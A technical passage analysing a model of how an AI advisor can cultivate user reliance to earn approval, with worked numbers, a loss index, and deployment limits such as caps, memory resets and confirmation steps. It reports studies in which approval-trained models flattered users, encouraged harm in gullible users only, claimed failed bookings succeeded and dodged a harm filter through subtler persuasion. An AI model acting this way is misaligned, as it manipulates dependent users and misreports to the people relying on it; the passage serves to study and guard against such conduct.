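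The theorem that more information can't hurt also depends on the person understanding the AI's strategy. Garber and colleagues consider someone who decides only from their own observations and infers nothing from the fact that the AI has asked. In this example, all six combinations are equally likely and not acting is worth 0.

| Situation | AI sees A | AI sees B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | +1 | +1 |
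| 2 | +2 | −3 |
| 3 | −4 | −4 |

If the person can identify all three situations, they approve only in situation 1, because the average payoff in situation 2 is −0.5. The pair's average payoff is then 1/3. If the person can only tell situation 3 from the other two, they approve in situations 1 and 2, because the average payoff across both is 0.25. The AI then asks for approval when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, which raises the pair's average payoff to 1/2.

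An AI pursuing the best result for this person would therefore have a reason not to tell them whether they were in situation 1 or 2. But a person who understood why the AI was asking could safely use that detail, because they would know that a request in situation 2 meant the AI had seen A.

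## How advice changes the weight it carries

The measures described so far assume that the influence coefficient ε is fixed, but it can grow, as it did for the driver who stopped checking the assistant's directions. Oberman also models how the advisor's messages change ε from round to round. An advisor can then accept slightly worse ratings now to gain more influence later.

### Growth, headroom and decay

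In Oberman's model, reliance follows the recursion

ε in the next round = (1 − δ) × ε now + η × (1 − ε now).

Here η is how strongly this round's message builds reliance. It is 0 for a plain answer and higher for a message that flatters the person or encourages them to depend on the advisor. The factor 1 − ε is how much further reliance can rise, so a message with η = 0.1 adds 0.1 to ε when the person ignores all advice (ε = 0), but only 0.01 when ε is 0.9. The decay rate δ is the share of existing reliance that wears off each round.

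An advisor *cultivates reliance* when it sends messages that raise ε in later rounds. If it does so every round with the same η, reliance settles at the level where the gain equals the loss:

η(1 − ε) = δε, so ε = η/(η + δ).

Each round, the gap between ε and this level shrinks to 1 − η − δ of its previous size.

With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the long-run level of reliance is 2/3. A person whose reliance starts at 0 reaches 0.1 after one round, 0.185 after two, 0.54 after ten and 0.64 after twenty. They get halfway to the long-run level in about four rounds. If the advisor then switches to plain answers, their reliance takes about fourteen rounds to halve. It falls more slowly than it rose because it loses only a fraction δ of its value each round, whereas the gap to the long-run level shrank by a fraction η + δ.

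The long-run level of reliance depends only on the ratio of η to δ. With η = 0.01 and δ = 0.005, it is still 2/3, but reaching it takes about ten times as long. Without decay, even the mildest cultivation eventually brings ε to 1.

### When cultivation pays

Whether an advisor has a reason to cultivate depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that the reward in each round is the approval the user gives the message:

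approval = q + αε.

The term q is the part of the rating that comes from the message's content. It is highest for a plain answer and lower by c for a cultivating message, which is slightly less useful. The term αε is the amount that reliance adds to the rating. Oberman reasons that people who already defer to the advisor second-guess it less, so they rate the same answer higher.

A cultivating message therefore costs c now. Compared with a plain answer, it raises the next round's ε by η(1 − ε), and a share 1 − δ of that increase survives each further round. The extra approval, discounted to the present, is

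αη(1 − ε) × [γ + γ²(1 − δ) + γ³(1 − δ)² + …] = αη(1 − ε)γ / (1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The return is highest at ε = 0, where there is the most headroom. If a cultivating message doesn't pay for itself there, it never will. Setting ε = 0 and the return equal to c gives the patience threshold:

γ* = c / (αη + c(1 − δ)).

An advisor with a γ at or below γ* always gives plain answers. For a more patient advisor, setting the return equal to c and solving for ε gives the level at which one more cultivating message stops paying for itself:

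ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ(1 − δ)) / (αηγ).

In Oberman's numerical example, α = 1, c = η = 0.1 and δ = 0, so γ* = 0.5. At γ = 0.45, the first cultivating message would return 0.082, less than its cost of 0.1, so the advisor only answers. At γ = 0.55, the first message returns 0.122 and the second, sent at ε = 0.1, returns 0.110. A third, sent at ε = 0.19, would return 0.099, so the advisor cultivates for two rounds and then answers forever. The table extends the example to more patient advisors, starting from ε = 0.

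| γ | Level at which cultivation stops paying | Rounds of cultivation | Final ε |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.45 | none, since it never pays | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 0.18 | 2 | 0.19 |
| 0.6 | 0.33 | 4 | 0.34 |
| 0.9 | 0.89 | 21 | 0.89 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 44 | 0.99 |

In the A/B example, where the person can guarantee 1 − ε per round, the advisor with γ = 0.9 reduces that guarantee from 1 to 0.11. It does all of this in the first 21 rounds, so someone who reviewed only its later messages would find just plain answers.

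When reliance doesn't decay, the threshold is the time it takes for the gains from cultivation to offset its losses. Cultivation is worthwhile if the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is longer than 1 + c/(αη) rounds. That is two rounds in the example, but eleven if each message builds reliance only a tenth as fast (η = 0.01, so γ* = 0.91). This is why Oberman considers limits on session length as a safeguard.

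### What changes when reliance fades

Oberman proves that the policy in the table is optimal when δ = 0. Nothing fades in this case, so a plan is just a list of the rounds in which to cultivate. Moving a cultivating message one round earlier raises the total whenever ε is below ε̂. Dropping a final cultivating message can't lower the total if the message gains no more than it loses, and adding one raises the total if it gains more than it loses. These steps turn any plan into a single block of cultivation at the start without lowering the total.

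With decay, he proves less. An advisor at or below γ* still never cultivates, and a more patient one never needs to once ε has reached ε̂. He does not prove where below ε̂ the more patient advisor stops. He computed the stopping point for four sets of parameters, and it was below ε̂ each time. With η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.9, the formula for ε̂ gives 0.84 and the computed stopping point is about 0.739. Constant cultivation would raise reliance only to 2/3, which is below both figures, so this advisor never stops cultivating. Where constant cultivation would carry reliance past the stopping point, the advisor lets reliance fade and then builds it up again.

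The figure of 0.739 can be reproduced by hand, although Oberman doesn't do so. The formula for ε̂ assumes that only plain answers follow the cultivating message, so that 95% of the added reliance survives each round. But this advisor keeps cultivating, and its later messages would have added some of that reliance anyway, so only 1 − δ − η, or 85%, of the first message's advantage survives each round. With that correction, the stopping point is 1 − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.85)/(0.1 × 0.9) = 0.739.

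If reliance fades fast enough, an advisor has no incentive to cultivate it. When the decay rate δ is at least αη/c, γ* is at least 1, so no advisor is patient enough to benefit from cultivation. With α = 1, c = 0.1 and η = 0.01, this happens when reliance fades by at least 10% a round.

### Good advice builds reliance too

The recursion doesn't account for the quality of the advice. In the model, a plain answer has η = 0 and builds no reliance, however accurate it is. This is odd given Oberman's own example, in which the driver sensibly stopped checking the directions because they were usually right, without any flattery.

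Suppose instead that plain answers also build reliance, at a rate of 0.05 compared with 0.1 for cultivating messages, and that δ = 0.05. An advisor that only answers then brings ε to 0.5 in the long run, compared with 2/3 for one that always cultivates. The incentive to cultivate is weaker because cultivation adds less to the reliance that plain answers would build anyway. With α = 1 and c = 0.1, repeating the calculation above gives a threshold of 0.71 instead of 0.51. Most of the reliance would come from plain answers, so removing the incentive to cultivate would not prevent it.

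Research on trust in automation focuses more on the quality of advice. In John Lee and Katrina See's 2004 account, experience with a machine changes people's trust in it, which changes how much they rely on it. Trust is well calibrated when it matches what the machine can do. By that standard, an ε of 0.9 may be fine for an excellent navigation app but reckless for a poor one. A driver would also start to ignore an app that kept sending them down dead ends, whereas bad advice doesn't reduce the advisor's influence in Oberman's recursion. His A/B advisor always directs the person to B, which is worthless to them, yet they keep approving of its answers and follow it more often. He deliberately leaves quality out so that his guarantees hold however bad the advice is. The recursion is most plausible for advice whose bad effects show up late or never, because people then have little to learn from.

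Economists have modelled habits in a similar way. In Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy's 1988 theory of addiction, past consumption builds up a stock of habit that wears off over time, and a larger stock leads to more consumption. But in their theory the consumer plans, and people who care little about the future are the most prone to addiction. In Oberman's model the advisor plans and the person chooses nothing, so the danger comes from an advisor that places a high value on future outcomes.

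Using a single number for all reliance also affects the result, because real trust varies by topic. Suppose building reliance on one topic does not change reliance on the others, and the topic comes up in one round out of ten. The later approval is then worth a tenth as much, and the threshold in the numerical example rises from 0.5 to 0.91. If trust does spread between topics, the single number is a better approximation, and an advisor could earn trust on easy questions and use it on hard ones.

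### What training on user feedback produces

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model trained on users' ratings learns to manipulate those users. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave a thumbs up or down. The researchers repeatedly trained the model on these ratings and collected new conversations.

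Harmful behaviour appeared within a few repetitions in all four settings. In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage drug use or violence when users wanted encouragement. When a booking tool failed, the model learned to say the booking had gone through, since users couldn't see the error. It agreed with political views, however extreme. When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, it played down the risks, because the simulated users who went ahead had a good experience and gave higher ratings afterwards.

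The last setting comes closest to an investment, since a later rating rewards the advice. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the setting is unrealistic, and they wrote the good experience into the simulation.

In another version of the therapy setting, only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. Their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions implied that they were independent. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the 2% and behave properly with everyone else, even when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility. Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter users excessively, barely detected the change. An average over all users would also miss it, even though it affected the people who depended on the advisor most.

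Attempts to prevent the behaviour had mixed results. Adding safety data, up to 75% of the total, did little. Having another model filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking setting the trained model switched from lying to casting doubt on whether the user should take the trip, which was harder to spot.

These experiments show that training on approval can produce manipulation, but they don't test Oberman's threshold because the conversations lasted only one or two turns, too short for reliance to build. When Williams and colleagues tried to optimize over as many as ten steps, training became unstable and the behaviour got no worse than with one or two. The model learned to manipulate users even when it had few or no later turns in which to benefit, which suggests that manipulation can increase approval immediately.

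### Flattery that costs nothing

Experiments with real people point the same way. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two, people imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticized their behaviour. In the other, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI over eight turns, and the AI either took their side or didn't.

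People rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live conversations, they also rated their likelihood of returning with similar questions 13% higher, or 0.61 of a point on a seven-point scale. They stated this intention after one conversation, and nobody checked whether they returned. The comparison was with an AI that disapproved of what they had done. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral version because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval.

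In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) compared sycophantic and challenging AIs with a neutral one that presented several perspectives without taking sides. For three weeks, 1,364 participants either discussed personal matters with one of these AIs every other day or had no AI. Those with the sycophantic version found the conversations more helpful than those with the neutral one, and were more inclined to act on the advice. People generally preferred to take personal problems to friends and family rather than to the AI, but sycophancy reduced this preference by 0.37 of a point on a seven-point scale, a small effect. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

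These results suggest that Oberman's c is often negative. He assumes it is positive, meaning that a message which builds dependence earns a little less approval than the best plain answer, and the patience threshold exists only because of that difference. If flattery earns higher ratings immediately, an advisor rewarded by approval will flatter at any γ, even with no memory and no later conversations, so short sessions would not remove the incentive.

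The three-week study gives less support to the idea that reliance keeps growing. Participants shifted towards asking the AI for advice early on, and the shift persisted. Of the measures taken after each conversation, only the feeling of being understood increased over time, while the intention to act on the advice did not. A recursion with a high η could produce this pattern by reaching its long-run level within a few sessions, but so could a one-off effect of a pleasant manner. The feeling of being understood also grew with the neutral AI, though more slowly. It grew even though Ibrahim and colleagues cleared the chat history after every conversation, so an effect can build up in the person even when the AI has no record of earlier conversations.

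Cheng and colleagues also found that trust is an unreliable guide to influence. In one experiment, they told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Those told it was an AI trusted it less and were less willing to return to it. But sycophantic replies made both groups about equally convinced that they had been in the right.

### Whether approval rises with reliance

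Oberman assumes that α is positive, meaning that people who rely on an advisor more also rate it more highly. His account of long-term cultivation depends on this assumption, even if flattery is rewarded immediately.

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect support. The researchers analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude for signs that it might distort users' beliefs, make value judgments for them or take over decisions that should reflect their values. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for this kind of harm received more thumbs up than average. The researchers also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training, and found that it sometimes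 scored the more disempowering reply higher, even though its developers had trained it to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies.

The ratings fit a positive α and a negative c equally well, since users may approve because they already defer to the assistant or because the reply flatters them. Separating the two explanations requires following the same people over time.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom who talked to an AI every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activations to make it more or less *relationship-seeking*, meaning warm, personal and apparently invested in the user. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale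 than the colder ones, but by the twentieth the difference was 4 points. Participants also became sadder about conversations ending, especially with the relationship-seeking versions, although most of the increase came in the final week, when they were about to lose access.

Kirk and colleagues also asked whether participants acted on the AI's advice, used its information or wanted to discuss problems with it between sessions, which is closer to ε than sadness at parting is. People who talked about emotional topics scored higher on this measure than people who talked about politics, and the difference grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Over the same month, emotional conversations lost their early advantage in how engaging and likeable people found the AI, and their helpfulness ratings fell even faster.

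Reliance and approval moved in opposite directions here, which is hard to reconcile with a large positive α. A small positive α is still possible, because boredom with the daily conversations could have hidden its effect. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the short-term preferences developers typically use in training overestimate how much people will like relationship-seeking AI in the long run. Rewarding an AI for ratings of first conversations would therefore give it a stronger incentive to seek relationships than rewarding it for ratings collected a month later, whereas in Oberman's model the longer view gives the stronger incentive.

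## Adding up lost control, and limits set at deployment

The guaranteed value describes a person's position at one moment. Over a long relationship, their reliance changes, and advice they followed earlier may have left them better or worse off. Oberman combines both changes in a single figure, the loss index, and uses it to judge three limits a developer could set when deploying an advisor.

### The loss index

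At any round, the index is

loss = what the person could attain alone at the start − what they can expect now.

Both amounts are discounted totals of the person's original utility. The amount the person can expect now is the total from the present round onward if they choose as well as possible given the messages the advisor actually sends. Both this amount and the guarantee are calculated with ε fixed at its present level. The expected amount is also an average over all the ways the earlier rounds could have gone.

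V is the most the person could earn alone from a given state, and W is their guaranteed value in that state. The index then splits into three terms.

1. The advisor's actual messages can't be worse for the person than the worst possible ones, so what the person can expect now is W plus some amount that is at least 0. Call that amount the credit.
2. The loss is therefore V at the start − W now − credit.
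3. Adding and subtracting V for the present state gives

loss = (V at the start − V now) + (V now − W now) − credit.

The *displacement* is the difference between V at the start and V now, which is the loss already caused by past advice moving the world to a worse state. The lost guarantee is the difference between V now and W now, and it comes from the person's present reliance. The credit is for an advisor that doesn't treat the person as badly as it could.

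The terms are more informative than their total. For the kind advisor that always recommends A, with ε = 0.9 and γ = 0.9, the lost guarantee and the credit are both 9, so the index is 0 even though the person depends on the advisor almost completely. Displacement can also be negative, for example when good advice gets someone a better job.

The displacement term includes changes the advisor didn't cause, a flaw Oberman doesn't discuss. Suppose a driver has no advisor, and in every round there is a 5% chance that a flood permanently destroys the only road. An open road is worth 1 a round and a destroyed one 0. At γ = 0.9, the driver could attain 6.90 at the start but only 0.53 on average after 50 rounds, so the formula gives a displacement of 6.37 at ε = 0. To isolate the advisor's effect, one would have to subtract the displacement the same person would have suffered without the advisor.

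### A state with no return

Oberman's example of displacement has a good state, worth 1 a round, and a bad state, worth 0. The person has only one action, to carry on, which leaves the state unchanged. The advisor has two messages. One also leaves the person in the good state, and the other, if the person follows it, moves them permanently to the bad state. An example is a driver whose app can direct them through a flooded ford that would ruin the car for good.

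Suppose ε stays at 0.05 and the advisor always sends the harmful message. The chance that the person is still in the good state after t rounds is 0.95ᵗ, which is about 60% after 10 rounds and 8% after 50. The table shows the index at γ = 0.9, where the most anyone can earn is 10. The credit is 0 throughout because the advisor always sends its worst message.

| Rounds since deployment | Chance of still being in the good state | Displacement | Lost guarantee | Loss index |
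| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 3.10 | 3.10 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 4.01 | 1.86 | 5.87 |
| 50 | 0.08 | 9.23 | 0.24 | 9.47 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9.94 | 0.02 | 9.96 |

The lost guarantee falls over time only because most people in this position have less left to lose. Anyone monitoring only that term would see steady improvement while the advisor ruined its users. If the advisor sent only the harmless message after the first 50 rounds, the credit would rise to 0.24 and cancel the lost guarantee, but the displacement of 9.23 would remain.

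One can also add up what the person loses in each round, discounting each loss back to the day of deployment. The total is 10 − 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 3.1, however long the relationship lasts.

This figure is so much lower than 9.96 because the two are discounted from different dates. A car that is useless from round 40 onward is a loss of 10 for its driver when discounted from round 40, but only 0.15 when discounted from deployment, because 0.9⁴⁰ is about 0.015. The index discounts from whichever round it describes, so it counts the whole remaining future of a ruined car at full weight, even if the accident happened long ago. Adding up the index over many rounds would therefore count the same loss repeatedly.

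The account from deployment is more useful than the index for someone deciding whether to start using an advisor. If γ = 0.9 is the chance that the relationship lasts another round, only about one user in 200 reaches round 50, so it is right that this round has little weight in the account. The index is more useful for finding out how well long-term users are doing now.

The index is a poor forecast because it holds ε fixed. The A/B advisor with γ = 0.9 raises ε from 0 to 0.89 in 21 rounds. On the day of deployment the index is 0, because the person doesn't yet follow any advice, but the person's total loss of control from that day on will be 4.7 out of 10.

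### A check made once

The simplest of the three limits is a check at deployment. Someone certifies that ε starts below a certain level, and afterwards the advisor may send only messages that move each round by no more than the current ε in total variation.

Every message passes the test on messages, because no message can move a round by more than ε. The certificate is accurate on the day of deployment, but the conversation then changes the number it certifies. The A/B advisor that raised ε from 0 to 0.89 would have passed the check at deployment and in every later round.

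Certifying a lower starting level wouldn't help, since this advisor started at 0. Suppose a developer promises that users will never lose more than 90% of what they could guarantee alone. In the same example, an advisor with γ = 0.95 would raise ε to about 0.95 and break the promise. Oberman proves that, for any promised limit below 100%, some advisor is patient enough to exceed it. A certificate therefore has to account for how long the relationship will last and how much the advisor will remember. He claims only that this kind of check can't rule out a large loss, not that the loss is large in every deployment.

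A developer could instead compare every message's effect with a fixed level, such as 0.1, for as long as the advisor is in use. At ε = 0.9, a message telling a person to do B when they would otherwise do A moves the round by 0.9, so the test would block it. Messages that build reliance without redirecting anyone would still pass, so reliance could keep growing, but the advisor could no longer use it to move people far from their default. However, the test would block good advice that departs from the default as well as bad. The developer would also need to know each user's ε and default in every round.

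Measuring reliance repeatedly is less demanding. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, includes a measure in which organisations periodically reassess how people rely on a system as it evolves or spreads. Reassessment would detect growth in reliance that a single check misses, but only after it had happened. At η = 0.1 with no decay, ε can rise from 0 to 0.65 in ten rounds.

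### A cap on influence

A cap keeps ε at or below a fixed level in every round, whatever happens in the conversation. By Oberman's bound on the loss from a given ε, the lost guarantee is then at most cap/(1 − γ)². The same bound applies to the loss counted from deployment, as long as the person follows their best unaided plan. In the two-state example, where ε is always 0.05, the bound is 5 and the actual loss counted from deployment is 3.1.

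A lower cap delays the harm but doesn't limit displacement, which approaches 10 in the two-state example at any positive ε. At ε = 0.05, half of all users have reached the bad state after 14 rounds. At ε = 0.01, this takes 69 rounds, and the loss from deployment falls to 0.83. A cap that protects people well in a short relationship may therefore hardly protect them in a long one.

A cap also does not remove the incentive to build reliance. If it allows even one cultivating message, an advisor patient enough to benefit will still send one.

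A cap also limits the benefit of good advice. If a developer set the same cap for everybody, people who do poorly without advice would lose the most. If the app is always right and the two drivers follow it two days in three, a cap of 0.05 would cut the unskilled driver's chance of reaching the station from 77% to 34%, but the skilled driver's only from 97% to 91%.

### How anyone could enforce a cap

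Oberman's theorem assumes that ε stays under the cap, but ε describes a person's behaviour and isn't a setting in the software. A developer could enforce a cap by rationing advice. If a random device outside the conversation let the advisor answer only one question in twenty, ε couldn't exceed 0.05 per question however trusting the person was, as long as they decided the rest for themselves. Armstrong and O'Rourke use a similar device in their counterfactual oracle, which hides a small random share of answers. A developer enforcing a strict cap would have to hide most answers, and few people would choose to use such a product.

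Most practical measures discourage reliance but don't cap it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists several, including statements about what a model can't do, an extra click at critical decisions, and fewer cues that make the system seem human, such as typing indicators. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) notes that measures which reduced overreliance often made systems less usable and less satisfying. A developer who optimizes for approval would therefore tend to remove these measures.

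*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* helps explain why such friction isn't a cap. In its model, people delegate more whenever the AI performs better than they do. Skill runs from 0 to 1, and the expected loss on a task is the square of the distance from 1, so an AI with a skill of 0.8 has a loss of 0.04. Friction that feels like an extra loss of 0.05 raises the perceived loss to 0.09, which makes the AI only as attractive as one with a skill of 0.7. People with skills between 0.7 and 0.8 would then delegate less, but anyone below 0.7 would still delegate more and more.

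People can also set limits for themselves. The LessWrong post *gradual disempowerment at the scale of one user* describes trying to write a first draft of important decisions before asking an AI, to stay in practice, and often failing. Its author is about 80% confident that good advice makes reliance grow rather than protecting against it. If so, improving the advice would make a self-imposed limit harder to keep.

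Any cap that institutions enforce has another weakness. Oberman notes that the people who run the institutions also use AI advisors, and may come to rely on them when deciding how strict the cap should be.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose a limit with a similar structure, but on changes in what people want rather than on how often they follow advice. They compare a person's expected preferences in each round with those under a baseline policy, such as minimal intervention by the AI or, in education, teaching by a human tutor. The AI must satisfy two conditions:

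- the sum of these differences over all rounds is at most B, the influence budget;
- the difference in any one round is at most δ_max.

Suppose a person would have a 90% chance of valuing A under the baseline policy and has an 80% chance with the AI. The difference is 0.1. With B = 1 and δ_max = 0.2, the AI may maintain that shift for ten rounds, after which the budget is used up and the person's preferences would have to return to the baseline. Any lasting change eventually uses up any budget, even if the person welcomes it. The index in the two-state example similarly keeps counting an old displacement in every later round.

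Kanwal and Tran intend the limit on each round to control how fast preferences change. As written, though, it restricts how far preferences are from the baseline, so the AI could cause the full permitted shift in a single round. To control speed, the formula would have to compare each round's difference from the baseline with the previous round's.

The proposal also can't replace a cap on ε. The driver who came to follow every direction still wants to reach the same places, so none of the added reliance would count against the budget. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to choose the baseline, measure the differences and set the size of the budget. Where nobody can observe preferences directly, they suggest comparing what people choose in a fixed test situation.

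### Resetting the advisor's memory

The remaining limit works on the advisor's incentive. A reset wipes the advisor's memory every τ rounds and, in Oberman's model, returns ε to a starting level. Suppose that level is 0 and reliance doesn't decay within a session. A cultivating message in the opening round costs c in approval and adds αη to the approval in each of the τ − 1 rounds that remain. It pays only if

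αη × (γ + γ² + … + γ^(τ−1)) > c.

Later cultivating messages have less time to pay off and less room to raise ε, so if the opening one doesn't pay, none does. For an advisor patient enough to cultivate without resets, solving for τ gives the longest session in which cultivation doesn't pay:

τ* = 1 + ln ε̂ / ln γ, where ε̂ = 1 − c(1 − γ)/(αηγ).

Here ε̂ is the level at which the same advisor would stop cultivating if nobody ever reset it. With α = 1, c = 0.1, η = 0.01 and γ = 0.95, ε̂ is 0.47 and τ* is about 15.6. An opening cultivating message would return 0.097 in a 15-round session and 0.102 in a 16-round session, so the advisor recovers the message's cost of 0.1, and sends it, only in the 16-round session.

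The change at 16 rounds is small in practice, as one can see by extending Oberman's example to longer sessions.

| Rounds per session | Cultivating messages the advisor sends | ε at the end of the session |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 30 | 12 | 0.11 |
| 60 | 34 | 0.29 |
| No reset | 64 | 0.47 |

Setting the limit slightly too high would therefore do little harm, but misjudging how quickly messages build reliance would matter much more. If η were 0.1 instead of 0.01, only sessions of one or two rounds would be short enough. A developer who knew η but not γ could limit sessions to 1 + c/(αη) rounds, which is 11 in the example and short enough for any γ. If c is negative, as the experiments on flattery suggest, no session is short enough.

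The starting level of 0 is also unrealistic. In this model, a person who begins every session at ε = 0 and receives only plain answers never follows any advice, so the advisor can neither harm nor help them. If people instead return with ε = 0.2, a cultivating message has less room to raise ε, and cultivation is worthwhile only in sessions of 22 rounds or more.

However, a higher starting level also lets the advisor do more harm if it cultivates for some other reason. By the last round of a session, ε can reach

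1 − (1 − η)^(τ−1) × (1 − starting level).

With 15 rounds and η = 0.01, this is 0.13 for a person who starts at 0 and 0.57 for one who starts at 0.5. A reset therefore doesn't limit the lost guarantee the way a cap does.

It doesn't limit displacement either. In the two-state example, suppose the harmful message also builds reliance at η = 0.01, and each 15-round session starts at ε = 0. An advisor that always sends this message has a 65% chance of moving the person to the bad state within one session. An advisor rewarded only by approval would have no reason to build reliance in so short a session, but one with another goal might.

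Wiping the advisor's memory may not reset ε at all, because reliance is partly the person's habit. The three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues suggests that effects can build up in people even when the AI remembers nothing. Oberman treats the gap between sessions as the time when reliance decays, so the gap may need to be long, but a user who can open a new session at once hardly has one. *Brainrot* (2026) points out that some developers let models end conversations to protect the models' own supposed welfare, while no similar measure protects users.

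Resets also discard useful memory. *Personalize-then-Store* (2026) says long-term memory makes AI agents more helpful and better at continuing earlier work. *The Memory Trap* (2026) says an assistant should remember things like a user's preference for concise answers or a project's conventions.

But *The Memory Trap* also shows that memory can distort later advice even when nobody intends it to. Its experiments compared AI agents in fresh sessions with and without memories of earlier, harmless conversations. Agents that remembered users who wanted emotional support overlooked errors in mathematics and favoured the user's weaker poems. One model, Sonnet 4.6, preferred the weaker poem 21% of the time without these memories and 55% with them. Agents that remembered users hurt by uncritical feedback did the opposite and found flaws in sound arguments. A reset would remove both distortions, along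 with the project conventions.

*Personalize-then-Store* recommends letting users inspect, correct and delete individual memories, so that they would lose less than by wiping everything. A user could, for example, keep project conventions and delete notes about a difficult week. But this leaves the decision to the person whose reliance on the advisor is in question, and they may not want to delete the memories that make it pleasant to talk to.

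### Steps that nobody can take back

Oberman argues for installing caps and resets at deployment, before any displacement has accumulated, because neither undoes it. He leaves open what limit on deployment could bound displacement itself. In the two-state example, removing the harmful message would bound it at any ε, but the developer would have to recognize every message that leads to a state with no way back.

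Asking people to confirm irreversible steps requires less foresight about individual messages. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* lists a measure in which a system identifies high-impact decisions and requires a human to take part in them. Suppose the driver has to confirm before entering the ford, and at this second decision also follows the advisor only 5% of the time. The chance of a ruined car falls from 5% to 0.25% per round, and the chance of still having a working car after 50 rounds rises from 8% to 88%. This assumes that the two decisions are independent. Someone who has stopped checking directions would probably confirm them without checking too, and then the extra step would change almost nothing.

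None of these limits restores a lost skill, and Oberman's index doesn't count the loss, because his model holds people's unaided competence fixed. Sharma and colleagues leave most loss of skill out of their definition of disempowerment, counting it only where people need the skill to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. A cap could at least slow the loss by leaving people some decisions to practise on. In the model in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, people who always delegate the same share of their tasks settle at a stable level of skill, whereas people who delegate more whenever the AI outperforms them can end up with none.

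## Estimating influence and fallback skill from data

We can't estimate ε from a log alone, because a log of what someone did after reading advice doesn't show what they would have done without it. Oberman notes that a person's default is observable in principle when an advisor is first deployed, because one can watch the person act alone. Once they use the advisor regularly, separating its contribution from theirs requires an experiment.

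### Randomizing the advice

Suppose a driver often reaches junctions where roads A and B are about equally good. At each one, the app's designers toss a coin to decide which road it recommends. Let p be the probability that the driver takes A when choosing for themselves. Under the mixture model, the driver takes A

- with probability (1 − ε)p + ε if the app recommends A;
- with probability (1 − ε)p if it recommends B.

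The difference between these two rates is ε. Dividing the lower rate by 1 − ε then gives p.

If the driver takes A 82% of the time when advised to take A and 42% of the time when advised to take B, ε is 0.82 − 0.42 = 0.40. The driver's unaided rate of taking A is 0.42/(1 − 0.40), or 70%. The designers can calculate both figures without switching the app off.

The rates also give the measures of control for a driver who values A at 1 and B at 0. With their present habits, the driver would get 0.42 a round if the app always recommended B, but they could guarantee 0.60 by taking A at every free choice. The app's deviation is 0.28 because recommending B lowers the rate of A from 70% to 42%.

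The estimate needs a lot of data. With 200 junctions under each recommendation, the 95% margin of error on ε is about ±0.09. Reducing it to ±0.05 takes about 600 junctions under each, or 1,200 in total. A driver who passes ten such junctions a day would need four months, and ε might change in that time. The same rates of 82% and 42% would come from a driver who ignored the app for the first two months (ε = 0) and followed it at ε = 0.8 for the next two, or from a group in which half the drivers had ε = 0 and half had ε = 0.8.

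Observing the driver without advice would test the mixture model itself, which predicts that they take A 70% of the time. If they take A 60% of the time instead, no single ε fits. When the app recommends A and the driver would have taken B, they would follow it 55% of the time, but in the reverse case they would follow it only 30% of the time. The estimate of 0.40 is the average of these two rates, weighted by how often each case arises.

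Repeating the experiment would show how reliance changes. Suppose two groups of users start at ε = 0.40. For ten rounds, one group gets plain answers and the other gets messages that encourage dependence. If ε is then 0.24 in the first group and 0.61 in the second, Oberman's recursion gives a decay rate δ of 0.05 and a cultivation rate η of 0.10. The studies of sycophantic and relationship-seeking AI used similar random assignment, but they measured attitudes and stated intentions instead of ε.

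Random advice is acceptable only where the options are about equally good, because otherwise half of the recommendations would be bad. People probably follow advice more readily in these cases than when they have a strong view. An estimate from equally good roads may therefore overstate how often the same driver would follow dangerous directions.

### Agreement, compliance and learning

Without randomization, the rate at which people agree with an advisor is not enough to determine ε. If an app always recommends A and a driver takes A 82% of the time, ε could be anywhere from 0, if the driver would have taken A equally often without the app, to 0.82, if they would never have taken it without the app.

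Asking people for their own answer first, as in the setting Wolczynski and colleagues study, avoids this problem. Suppose a radiologist and an AI initially agree on 80 scans out of 100, and the radiologist switches to the AI's answer on 8 of the other 20. Her final decisions match the AI's 88% of the time, but she accepted its advice in only 40% of the cases where it could have changed her answer.

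Wolczynski and colleagues let this acceptance rate vary with the expert's confidence in her own judgment and the confidence the AI reports. A single ε for each person would average over both. The procedure may reduce the reliance it is meant to measure, because someone who has committed to an answer may defend it. It also makes the expert practise forming her own judgment, which a driver following turn-by-turn directions never has to do.

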